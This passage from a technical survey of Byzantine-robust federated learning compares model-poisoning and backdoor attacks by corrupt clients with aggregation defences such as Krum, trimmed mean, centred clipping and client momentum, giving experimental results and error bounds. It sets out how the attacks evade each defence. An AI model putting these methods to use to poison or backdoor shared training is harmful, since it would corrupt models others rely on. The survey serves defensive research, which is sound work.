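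Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with 20% of 51 clients corrupt and z = 1. Their network was weak even for 2019, reaching only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The attack caused a relative drop in accuracy of 28% with plain averaging, 45% with a trimmed mean and 66% with Krum, a rule that uses only the update closest to its neighbours. This ranking makes sense because averaging mixes the false update with honest ones, while Krum can use the false update alone. Plain averaging is still a poor defence because one enormous update defeats it. An attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses can have one client send an enormous update and the others send small shifts.

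Corrupt clients can hide a backdoor in the same way. With z = 0.2 and 12 corrupt clients, Baruch and colleagues trained the image model to give a fixed answer whenever a bright square appeared in one corner. The backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of test images under three robust rules, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 52% and 56%. Under plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 7% of test images. On handwritten digits, a stronger version of the attack succeeded every time against plain averaging.

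These experiments gave every client data from the same distribution, as in a data centre. Data vary much more across phones or hospitals, which widens the range in which an attacker can hide but makes that range harder to estimate from a few clients.

### Attacks designed for a known defence

Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, perhaps because the operator published it to build trust. In each round, the attacker works out which way each parameter would move without an attack. It then looks for the false updates that move the aggregate as far as possible in the opposite direction.

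Against Krum, the attacker places one false model as far back as it can while still getting Krum to select it, and surrounds that model with near copies so that it has close neighbours. To find the distance, the attacker starts with a large value and halves it until Krum selects the false model.

Corrupt clients can bias the trimmed mean by reporting values just beyond the honest extreme on the wrong side. Suppose 20 of 100 clients do this and the rule trims 20 values at each end. The rule removes all the corrupt values, but also the 20 honest values at the other end. If honest values follow a bell curve, the average of the remaining 60 is about 0.42 standard deviations from the honest mean.

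The table gives error rates for a small neural network trained on handwritten digits, with 20 of 100 clients corrupt. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only the clients it controls.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median of each parameter | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

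Against Krum and the median, attackers with partial knowledge did nearly as much harm as attackers with full knowledge. An attacker who guessed the wrong aggregation rule could still do damage, because attacks built for one rule also worked, to varying degrees, against others.

Some of these rules have proofs of a nearly optimal error rate, and the attacks don't contradict them. For the trimmed mean, the proven rate is of order α/√m + 1/√(Nm), up to logarithms, with the same α/√m term as in the untrusted-batches problem. But the constant can be large, as it was for the filters, and each client computed its update from a minibatch of only 32 images. The proofs also assume that honest clients draw from the same distribution, whereas Fang and colleagues deliberately gave some clients more images of certain digits. Even for logistic regression, a simple model that the theory covers, an attack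 with full knowledge raised the error under the trimmed mean from 12% to 52%.

### Attackers who do not communicate

The attacks of Baruch et al. and Fang et al. require corrupt clients to share information in every round. On a large network of phones, this would take something like a botnet, which is costly to run and easier to detect. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) ask whether corrupt clients can attack without sharing information. In their scenario, malware infects phones and then alters each phone's updates using only that phone's data and the global models it has received.

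Each infected client first trains honestly, then adds a vector of length μ that points in the opposite direction to its honest result (μ was the mean in the previous attack). The client bases μ on how much each parameter of the global model has changed from round to round, since this indicates how large a change the server has been accepting. For each parameter, it takes the median of these changes plus four times their typical deviation from the median, and μ is the length of the resulting vector.

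The infected clients act alike without communicating during training, because they start each round from the same global model and run the same code to calculate their direction. They are not really independent, though, since one author wrote the malware for all of them.

With 20% of clients corrupt, the XFED attack lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by 12 to 15 percentage points when the server used the median, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest. With four newer defences, including FLAME, accuracy fell by about 80 points, which left the model close to guessing. With FLTrust, in which the server compares updates with a small trusted dataset, it fell by about 7 points. On the same data, the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues lowered accuracy by at most 12 points against any defence.

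Mouri and colleagues say that XFED beats earlier attacks in almost all cases, but their results against the older rules are more mixed. On handwritten digits, the attack of Fang and colleagues did more harm than XFED against both the median and the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10 with the median, XFED lowered accuracy by 26 points, while PoisonedFL, a 2025 attack by Xie, Fang and Gong that uses fake clients, lowered it by 38. XFED's clearest advance is against the newer defences, five of which failed on handwritten digits with only 5% of clients corrupt.

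Most of the experiments used 100 clients or fewer with similar data. Mouri and colleagues also simulated 50,000 clients, with 500 in each round, and found a similar pattern. When they made clients' data less alike, the attack reduced accuracy less, partly because the models were less accurate to begin with.

They also describe their study as the first on model poisoning without collusion. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) had already considered backdoor attackers who don't cooperate, so only the attack on overall accuracy under robust rules is new.

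### Corrupt updates compared with corrupt data

A client that can send any update can do at least as much harm as one that can only corrupt its data, because it can train on the corrupted data and send the result. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, clients that could send any update did far more harm. It is hard to tell whether this advantage is real or whether the data-poisoning attacks in these experiments were weak.

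Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that sending false gradients and choosing false data give an attacker equivalent power in one setting. In personalised federated learning, each client n has its own model θₙ and the server keeps a shared model ρ. Training minimises the clients' errors on their own data plus a penalty for the distance between each θₙ and ρ. Suppose a single attacker wants to bring ρ to a target x. If the attacker can do this by sending false gradients that converge, then some dataset would bring ρ as close to x as the attacker likes, and the converse also holds.

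The proof replaces the false gradients with a false personal model, and then replaces that model with data. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance. Training then ends with ρ equal to the average of the N personal models, so to bring ρ to x the attacker needs a personal model equal to

Nx − (the sum of the other clients' personal models at that point).

This is the model-replacement formula again, in terms of models instead of updates. To get such a model from data, the attacker makes up random inputs and labels them with the model it wants, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains. With enough examples, honest training on the attacker's device recovers that model.

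The theorem requires convex error functions, so it does not cover most neural networks. It also requires that any client with enough data can make the system learn its preferred model, whatever the others send. This property is natural for personalised learning, but it implies no limit on how much data an attacker may supply. A system that caps each client's contribution may be safer than the theorem suggests.

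Where the equivalence applies, poisoned data is the harder threat to deal with. A client that poisons its data can still hand over its whole dataset and prove that it followed the protocol. When people legitimately disagree, such as about which words are abusive, it can also claim that the data reflects its honest opinion. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that replacing the squared distance with a smoothed version of the plain distance gave good protection, because this limits how much any one client can influence the shared model.

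Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, reach a different conclusion for servers that use a robust aggregation rule. They object that the 2022 theorem covers only non-robust training, although it allows penalties that limit each client's influence. They split a model's error into two parts. The optimisation error is how far training falls short of the best fit to honest clients' examples, and the generalisation error is the difference between performance on those examples and on new ones.

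Earlier work had found that arbitrary updates and poisoned data are about equally harmful in terms of optimisation error. A good robust rule limits the damage from arbitrary updates to the same order as the damage poisoned data can cause. Boudou and colleagues show that the generalisation error can differ between the two threats.

They measure stability, which is the largest change in the trained model's error on any input when one honest example changes. An unstable method can fit its examples well and still do badly on new ones. Their main results assume convex errors with gradients that vary smoothly and have length at most C. The server takes T steps of size η. With b corrupt clients out of N, it averages the N − b gradients that vary least among themselves. For poisoned data, the instability is at most

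2ηC²T · ( b/(N − b) + 1/((N − b)m) ),

and no analysis of this rule can improve the bound by more than a constant factor. The second term is the ordinary effect of one example among all the honest ones. The first comes from corruption, and larger batches do not reduce it.

For Byzantine clients, the first term grows to at least order √(b/(N − 2b)) when b is at least N/3. The table compares the two for 100 clients, ignoring constant factors.

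| Corrupt clients | Poisoned data, b/(N − b) | Byzantine clients, √(b/(N − 2b)) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.95 |

Poisoned data can make training unstable. For example, three clients have gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99, one client is corrupt, and the server averages the two gradients closest to each other. These are 0 and 0.99, so the average is about 0.5. If one of the first client's ten examples changes and moves that client's gradient to −0.1, the closest pair becomes −0.1 and −1. The average is then −0.55, and training moves in the opposite direction.

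Byzantine clients can do more damage than data poisoners for two reasons. Their updates don't have to be gradients of any real error function, so they can exceed C. They can also watch what honest clients send and change their behaviour when a single example changes, whereas a data poisoner must fix its dataset before training. An attacker who can't see the honest clients' messages loses the second advantage.

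The proven gap in instability between Byzantine clients and poisoned data is only a factor of about two when a third of the clients are corrupt, and it becomes large only as the corrupt share approaches half. Attackers are more likely to control a small share, where the theory is incomplete. With 5 corrupt clients out of 100, the upper bounds on instability are of order 0.05 for poisoned data and 0.23 for Byzantine clients, but nobody has proved that Byzantine clients can cause that much.

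Boudou and colleagues simulated training with 15 clients, of which one to seven were corrupt. Each client had one example, and training made five passes through the data. The error from poisoned data closely matched the theoretical bound, while a Byzantine attack tailored to this setup did clearly more harm at every number of corrupt clients. The simulation used the same one-parameter problem as the proofs, so it confirms the theory but doesn't show how large the gap between the two attacks is for real models. In that problem, the generalisation error is also only 1/(4(N − b)) of the instability, where N − b is the number of honest clients. This fraction is a fortieth with ten honest clients and much smaller with thousands.

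If the gap carries over to practice, it would be worth requiring clients to prove that they computed their updates from data they committed to in advance. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let the server check this without seeing the data. A malicious client would then be no more powerful than a data poisoner, though it could still choose what data to commit to.

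## Robust rules for combining client updates

A server can limit the harm from corrupt updates by replacing the weighted average with a robust aggregation rule, such as a median. How well this can work depends on the batch size m, because a one-step gradient, like a histogram, is an average over m samples. If the gradient for a single sample has standard deviation σ in each parameter, the update has standard deviation σ/√m. Corrupt clients can shift their updates by an amount of this order without being detected, so the α/√m error from the untrusted-batches problem also appears here.

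Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a lower limit on the error. In their example, N clients each hold m samples from a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and the server has to estimate its mean. This is a simple case of training, since the mean is the model with the smallest average squared distance to the samples. Every algorithm has a constant probability of an error of at least order

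α/√m + √(d/(Nm)).

The first term, the corruption term, is α times the chance error of a single client, as in the bound of Konstantinov and colleagues for classifiers. More clients reduce only the second term, the ordinary chance error. With α = 0.1, m = 100 and N = 1,000, the corruption term is 0.01. The chance term is also 0.01 for ten parameters, but 3.2 for a million. The corruption term is larger only when N exceeds d/α², which is 100 million clients for a million parameters. Training can tolerate large chance errors because they partly cancel over the rounds.

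### Running the rules on five updates

Suppose the model has a single parameter and five clients send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100. The last client is corrupt, and the four honest updates average 1.0. The computation figures in the table ignore constant factors, and most come from *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023).

| Rule | Result | Computation | Characteristic failure |
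|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20.8 | Nd | One huge update controls it |
| Median of each parameter | 1.0 | Nd | It ignores honest minorities |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | Nd log N | It fails if more clients are corrupt than it allows for |
| Krum | 1.0 | N²d | It relies on one client's update |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | Nd + d/ε² for accuracy ε | It can settle between groups of honest clients |
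| Centred clipping | 1.06 | Nd per step | It depends on a starting point and a distance limit |

The trimmed mean drops the b smallest and b largest values. Here b = 1, so it drops 0.9 and 100. The result is slightly too high because the rule removes the lowest honest value along with the false one.

Yin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of parameters, training with the trimmed mean matches their lower bound on the error up to logarithmic factors. Their error bound for the median has an extra term of order 1/m, where m is the number of samples per batch. This term arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Adding clients doesn't close that gap, but larger batches shrink it because an average over many samples has a more symmetric distribution. For ten million phones with 20 samples each and α = 1%, the extra term is 0.05 and the corruption term only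 0.002, ignoring constants. The extra term would be smaller for hospitals with large batches. However, the median needs no estimate of α, and its theorem allows gradients with heavier tails.

Yin and colleagues also tested both rules on handwritten digits with 40 clients, two of which had consistently wrong labels. The accuracy of logistic regression fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging. It was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

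Some rules can fail even when every client is honest. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give an example in which each client's update is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but with an odd number of clients, the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. They also trained a digit classifier on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Each of the 16 clients computed its update from a single image. The median, the geometric median and Krum learned only the two most common digits and reached about 75% accuracy, which is those digits' share of the data. The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not limited in this way. Larger minibatches would make the problem less severe, since each update would mix several digits.

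Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its N − b − 2 nearest neighbours, and selects the update with the lowest score. According to *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026), Krum's guarantee requires N to be at least 2b + 3. Suppose b = 1 and five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100. Each score then uses two neighbours, so each 1.0 scores 0.01, 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and 100 scores about 19,600. Krum returns one client's update, so it loses the noise reduction of a plain average, which with 100 honest clients has a tenth of the noise of a single update. Multi-Krum recovers some of this reduction by averaging several low-scoring updates. Both versions compare every pair of clients, or about 50 million pairs for 10,000 phones.

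The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Minimizing the total squared distance would give the plain average instead. With one parameter, the geometric median equals the ordinary median, and with several, it treats each update as a whole instead of taking each parameter separately. It has no general formula, so the server has to approximate it step by step. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that when honest updates form several groups, the geometric median can be a compromise that matches no client's direction.

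Karimireddy and colleagues designed centred clipping to avoid these failures. It starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's aggregate, and moves to

v + (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖),

where xᵢ is client i's update and τ is a distance limit. Updates within τ of the guess count in full. The rule shortens larger differences to length τ, so one corrupt client can contribute at most τ/N to the step. With v = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, the differences in the example are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Their average is 0.26, so the result is 1.06.

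The proof for centred clipping covers α up to 0.1. If ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates, the squared error after enough steps is at most of the order of 4,000αρ². At α = 0.1 this bound allows an error of 20ρ, which is too large to offer practical protection. However, Karimireddy and colleagues didn't try to find the best constant. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) shows that attackers can also exploit the starting point, getting past centred clipping by placing their updates relative to the aggregate that the server broadcast.

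### A common measure of robustness

Allouah and colleagues propose a single number, κ, for comparing aggregation rules. A rule is (b, κ)-robust if, for any N updates and any choice of N − b of them as the honest ones, the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most κ times the honest updates' average squared distance from that average. The condition covers every choice because the server has no way to identify the honest updates. If κ = 0.25, the output's distance from the honest average is at most half the honest updates' root-mean-square distance from it. If all honest updates are identical, the rule must return that update.

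No rule can have κ below b/(N − 2b). Suppose N = 100 and b = 10, and 90 clients send 0 while ten send 1. If the 90 are the honest clients, their variance is 0, so the rule must return 0. But the honest clients could instead be the ten that sent 1 and 80 of those that sent 0. The honest average is then 1/9 and the honest variance is 8/81. The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is 1/81, an eighth of the variance, and κ must be at least 0.125.

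The table compares this limit with the values that Allouah and colleagues prove for each rule, using a slightly modified Krum.

| κ for N = 100 | b = 10 | b = 20 | b = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 2.7 | 36 |
| Krum | 6.8 | 8 | 18 |
| Median and geometric median | 5.1 | 7.1 | 36 |

Among these rules, only the trimmed mean has a κ that approaches zero as the corrupted fraction does. For the other three, κ is at least 1/3 even with a single corrupt client. Suppose half of the honest clients send −1 and half send +1, so their average is 0 and their variance is 1. If one corrupt client sends +1, then +1 becomes the majority value, and those three rules all return 1.

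Allouah and colleagues reduce this problem with nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each update with the average of its N − b nearest updates, counting the update itself. Averaging brings the honest updates much closer together. If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

8b/(N − b) · (κ + 1).

With one corrupt client among 100, this lowers the proven κ for the median from 4.1 to 0.41. With ten corrupt clients, the formula gives 5.4, which is no better than the 5.1 for the median alone.

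*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives a smaller coefficient, 2b/(N − 3b), for a version of the Huber estimator. This estimator minimises squared distances to nearby updates and plain distances to those farther away. Centred clipping converges to such an estimator if the server repeats the step with the same τ. For N = 100, the coefficient is 0.29 with ten corrupt clients and 1 with 20. The formula gives no guarantee once a third of the clients are corrupt.

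The server usually has to guess b. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) bounds Krum's κ by 6(N − b)/(N − b − b̂), where b̂ is the server's guess. If 10 of 100 clients are corrupt, guessing 40 instead of 10 raises the bound from 6.8 to 10.8. Guessing too low can be much worse, because a trimmed mean that drops fewer values at each end than there are corrupt clients can leave an enormous false value in the average.

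### Attacks spread over many parameters

The coefficients above don't depend on the number of parameters d, but the errors they allow do, because the spread of the honest updates adds up over all parameters. If each parameter has noise of σ/√m, an honest update typically lies √d·σ/√m from the average, so a fixed κ allows an error that grows with √d.

Attackers can make the median's error grow with the number of parameters. If a tenth of the clients are corrupt, they can raise the median of each parameter by about 0.14 standard deviations, as in the coin example. In a model with a million parameters, these shifts combine into an error of about 140·σ/√m. The corruption term in Yin and colleagues' lower bound is of order α/√m regardless of the number of parameters.

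*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves error bounds with a corruption term of α√d/√m for the median and αd/√m for the trimmed mean. The median's bound also requires more than about 4d clients, so it doesn't cover a model with a million parameters trained by a few thousand phones. These results assume that the gradients are well behaved. If the server knows only that their variance is bounded in every direction, the dependence on α is worse too. In that case, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), rules that treat each parameter separately have an error of order σ√(αd), compared with σ√α for the best estimators.

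An attack that is invisible in each parameter can be obvious when the server looks at all of them together. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, and ten of 100 clients raise every parameter by one honest standard deviation. No single value looks suspicious. But along the direction in which all parameters rise together, the honest standard deviation is still the same, while the corrupt updates are shifted by 100 times that amount.

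Spectral filtering searches for such directions:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the updates and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest clients could plausibly produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, remove the updates that lie furthest out in that direction, or reduce their weights, and repeat.

This is the same idea as variance-based filtering of sample batches, but it uses directions instead of sets of words. In the example, the attack raises the variance along the shared direction to about 900 times its value among honest clients. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) reports that training with high-dimensional estimators from robust statistics achieves a nearly optimal error rate, including in its dependence on d.

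The guarantees are less useful when there are fewer clients than parameters. With 100 clients and 10,000 parameters, chance alone makes the variance of honest updates look more than 100 times its true value in some direction. The server has to set its variance threshold above this level. An attacker that shifts each parameter by only 0.3 standard deviations adds about 80 times the true variance, which could go unnoticed.

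Spectral filtering can also require a lot of memory and computation. For a million parameters, the covariance matrix has 10¹² entries and takes up about 4 terabytes in 32-bit format. Karimireddy and colleagues describe such methods as scaling quadratically with the number of parameters in every round. A server with relatively few clients can avoid the full matrix, because the direction of greatest variance is a combination of the N centred updates and can be found from an N × N table of their inner products. This takes about as much computation as Krum. But the server still has to store all the updates, which again takes 4 terabytes for 1,000 clients and a billion parameters, whereas plain averaging needs only a running total. Karimireddy and colleagues also question whether more accurate estimates of the mean lead to better models.

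### Averaging each client's updates over rounds

Good protection in each round is not enough, because corrupt clients can repeat a small shift, as in the attack of Baruch and colleagues. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this defeats every method that ignores which client sent which update in earlier rounds. For any such method there is a training problem on which the final error exceeds the best possible by at least order

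ασ²/μ,

where σ² is now the variance of an honest client's update and μ measures how steeply the error curves upwards around its minimum. More rounds don't remove this excess. All the rules in the table of five updates are subject to the theorem, including centred clipping.

A server that doesn't track clients across rounds can't overcome corruption by training for longer, just as an analyst of pooled data can't overcome it by collecting more samples. If the server links each client's updates across rounds, a client's T minibatches of m samples act like a single batch of up to mT samples. The comparison isn't exact, because the model changes between rounds and clients eventually reuse their data.

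Client momentum is a simple way to use this link. Instead of sending its latest gradient gᵢ, each client keeps a running average uᵢ and sends that:

uᵢ ← β·uᵢ + (1 − β)·gᵢ.

With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. If an honest client's noise is independent from round to round, averaging reduces its standard deviation by a factor of √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), to 23% of its original size, but leaves a constant shift unchanged. A false update that was one standard deviation from the honest average is therefore 4.4 standard deviations away after averaging, or 14 if β = 0.99. The attacker can still hide by making its shift smaller, but then it does less harm.

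The averaging has to happen before the server combines the updates. If the server instead averages its aggregates over several rounds, each aggregate already contains the shift.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum works with any rule that meets their robustness condition, which resembles (b, κ)-robustness. The average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is of order

√(σ²(1/N + α)/T),

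so it approaches zero as training continues. Without corrupt clients, α drops out of the formula. With 100 clients and α = 0.1, training takes about 11 times as many rounds to reach the same bound as it would if every client were honest, ignoring constants.

The theorem assumes that all clients draw from the same distribution and that the same clients remain corrupt throughout. If an attacker could corrupt a different set of clients in each round, the lower bound would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. This is practical for hospitals, but phones return too rarely. The phones that contributed to the 3,000-round Gboard run did so only about twice each, which leaves almost nothing to average.

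Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, measured the effect of noise separately from attacks. They trained a small network on handwritten digits with 17 honest clients that had similar data and used one image per update. Without momentum, Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median gave much worse results than plain averaging with momentum. Adding client momentum brought their results close to plain averaging's. When clients had very different data and used 64 images per update, momentum made little difference, because it doesn't remove the error caused by differences between clients.

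### How the rules compare in experiments

Karimireddy and colleagues compared five rules on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Five clients were corrupt in most tests, and 11 were corrupt in tests of inner-product manipulation, an attack designed to make the aggregate point away from the average of the honest updates. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all the tests.

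Allouah and colleagues tested the rules on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them corrupt, whose data differed greatly from one another. All honest clients used momentum with β = 0.9. Without corrupt clients, plain averaging reached 98% accuracy. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
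| Median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

These are the highest accuracies during training, so the final models may have been less accurate. Mixing improved the worst result for every rule, including the trimmed mean, whose proven coefficient it doesn't improve. But against the attack that uses small shifts, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%.

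*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) tested seven rules against six attacks. Its proposed rule resembles the Huber estimator, but the new rule's penalty stops growing beyond a cutoff, so a very remote update has no influence. The table gives accuracies for six of the rules at one level of difference between clients. Bit flipping usually means that corrupt clients reverse the sign of their updates.

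| Rule | Small shifts | Bit flipping | Inner-product manipulation | Worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 91% | 9% | 91% | 9% |
| Krum | 90% | 10% | 94% | 10% |
| Huber estimator | 95% | 10% | 81% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean | 92% | 34% | 75% | 34% |
| Median | 91% | 76% | 53% | 53% |
| Truncated quadratic | 92% | 95% | 96% | 92% |

The two studies got different results for the older rules. The geometric median had the highest worst-case accuracy in the 2023 experiment and the lowest in this one, while the median's worst-case accuracy was 19% in the first and 53% in the second. Krum's accuracy under small shifts was 10% in the first study and 90% in the second. The attacks, the data and the clients' settings seem to matter at least as much as the rule.

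In another test on handwritten digits, *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) combined a different form of momentum with Krum, the median and the geometric median. All three rules withstood three attacks, whereas plain averaging stayed at chance accuracy under one attack and its accuracy collapsed late in training under another. Krum learned fastest but was slightly less accurate than the geometric median in some tests, and the median's accuracy occasionally dropped sharply.

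The truncated quadratic has a large lead, but that result comes from its designers' own tests, which used attacks developed for other rules. Centred clipping also did well against existing attacks until someone designed an attack for it. Like Krum and the trimmed mean, the truncated quadratic also needs an estimate of the number of corrupt clients.

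## How differences between honest clients limit robustness

Suppose a server has ten clients, at most three of them corrupt, and each client reports one number. Seven report 0 and three report 1. If the three clients that reported 1 are corrupt, the honest average is 0. If three of the clients that reported 0 are corrupt, the honest clients reported four 0s and three 1s, which average 3/7, or about 0.43. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any estimate of the honest average is off by at least half of 3/7, or about 0.21, in one of them.

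Larger batches don't help, because the example already treats every reported number as exact. Adding clients in the same proportions or training for more rounds doesn't help either. When all honest clients draw from one distribution, their reports move closer together as batches grow, so a client that stays far from the others must be corrupt. When honest clients' distributions differ, an honest client can also stay far from the others, however many samples it has.

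The guarantees for learning from untrusted batches also include an error from the client shift ω that larger batches don't reduce. This error can remain even when no client is corrupt, because the target may be any distribution within ω of every honest client's distribution. In federated training, the target is usually the honest clients' average, so a plain average doesn't have this error when every client is honest. With this target, the unavoidable error depends on both the fraction of corrupt clients and how much clients differ.

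If honest clients' updates are a root-mean-square distance G from their average, the updates from a fraction α of those clients can be as far as about G/√α from it. Including or excluding those clients changes the average by about √α·G, and the server can't determine which average is right. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that, correspondingly, no training algorithm can guarantee a model at which the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient is below order αG², however long it runs.

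### Two measures of difference

This limit assumes that a single number G bounds the differences at every possible model, which is false even for simple regression. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two honest clients and a model y = w·x with one weight. One client's only data point is x = 1, y = 0, and the other's is x = 0, y = 1. If the error is half the squared difference between the prediction and y, the clients' gradients are w and 0. Their average is w/2, and their mean squared distance from it is w²/4, which grows without bound as w moves away from 0.

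Allouah and colleagues therefore use (G, B)-dissimilarity, a condition that was already common in work on federated training without attackers. It requires that, for every model,

(1/(N − b)) Σ ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²,

where the sum runs over the honest clients, gᵢ is client i's gradient and g is the honest clients' average gradient. The two-client example satisfies this with G = 0 and B = 1.

At the best model g is zero, so G measures how much the honest clients' gradients still differ there. B measures how much more they differ as the model gets worse. In the example, the client with x = 0 has no information about w, so its gradient stays at zero however bad the model is. If instead each honest client's error is half the squared distance between the model and that client's own best model aᵢ, the gradients differ by the same amounts at every model, so B = 0 and G is the standard deviation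 of the aᵢ.

A model with enough parameters may fit every honest client's data perfectly, in which case G = 0. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the exact optimum despite corrupt clients, because honest gradients shrink together and false ones increasingly stand out. The guarantee requires B² to be below 1/(60cα), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and α = 0.1, B² must be below 0.17. Extra parameters also cannot make G zero when clients give different answers to the same input. If one person follows "see you" with "later" and another with "tomorrow", no shared model that sees only those two words can fit both perfectly.

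### The error that remains after training

The effect of G and B on training follows from the coefficient κ, which bounds a robust rule's squared error as a multiple of the honest updates' spread. If clients send exact gradients, the squared error of the aggregate is at most κ(G² + B²‖g‖²). The aggregate is sure to point in a useful direction only while this is smaller than ‖g‖², the squared length of the true gradient. The two are equal when

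‖g‖² = κG²/(1 − κB²).

Closer to the optimum than this, corrupt clients may be able to cancel the honest gradient completely. If κB² is 1 or more, they may be able to do so at any model.

Ruan and colleagues prove that this expression is also the error floor for training with minibatches, up to a constant factor. With 10 corrupt clients out of 100, no rule can have a κ below 0.125. At that κ, with G = 1, the floor is 0.125 for B = 0, 0.25 for B = 2 and 0.57 for B = 2.5, and it becomes infinite at B = 2.83.

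Without momentum there is also a noise floor of order κσ²/(1 − κB²), where σ² is the variance of one client's gradient due to random sampling. This variance falls as 1/m, where m is the batch size, so larger batches lower the noise floor but leave the part due to G unchanged. Client momentum removes the noise floor because each client's chance errors average out over rounds. In the theorem, the number of rounds that momentum averages over grows at least as fast as √T, where T is the total number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, each client has to average at least about its last 100 gradients.

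Ruan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds. For any G, B and κ with κB² < 1, there is a training problem and a rule with coefficient κ for which the floor due to G is unavoidable, with or without momentum. A similar construction shows that the noise floor is unavoidable without momentum. In both cases, the rule makes the largest error κ allows and always pushes the model in a harmful direction. Nobody can therefore prove a better guarantee from κ alone, though the median or the trimmed mean might still do better on a particular problem.

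A simulation with one parameter and only honest clients used an artificial rule whose squared error was exactly κ times the spread. The final error rose with B², and a larger κ reduced the range of B² that training could tolerate. Further tests trained a small network on handwritten digits and a larger one, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10. All these tests had 17 clients, four of them corrupt in the attacks on the digit model. When clients had very different data and used very small minibatches, momentum improved the results both without an attack and under all three attacks tested, but the robust rules still did worse than plain averaging over only the honest clients, even without an attack.

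Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, studied how much computation it takes to reach the floor when B = 0. They split the final gradient into a permanent part, of order √κ·G, and a part ε that shrinks with more computation. For general non-convex problems, the number of gradient computations needed to overcome sampling noise is at least proportional to

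σ²(κ + 1/(N − b))/ε⁴.

With 10 corrupt clients out of 100 and the lowest possible κ, this number is about 14 times what it is with 100 honest clients, ignoring constants. Halving ε multiplies it by 16. Adding clients reduces 1/(N − b), but κ doesn't change if the corrupted fraction stays the same.

Shi and colleagues use variance reduction, another way of averaging out sampling noise, in a method that matches the lower bounds for non-convex problems up to logarithmic factors. For strongly convex problems, where the error curves upwards in every direction, they add Nesterov's acceleration, a form of momentum. The floor they prove in that case is higher than the lower bound by a factor of √(L/μ), where L and μ measure the steepest and gentlest curvature. Their analysis, unlike that of Ruan and colleagues, doesn't cover B above zero, so it leaves out least-squares regression in general.

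### How many corrupt clients are too many

The condition κB² < 1 also limits the corrupted fraction. The lowest possible κ is b/(N − 2b), so even a perfect rule needs b·B² < N − 2b, which is the same as

b/N < 1/(2 + B²).

Allouah and colleagues prove that the limit holds for every algorithm, including those that use no aggregation rule of this kind. They call 1/(2 + B²) the breakdown point. It is 1/2 when B = 0, as in earlier theory, and falls to 1/3 when B = 1, 1/6 when B = 2 and 1/11 when B = 3.

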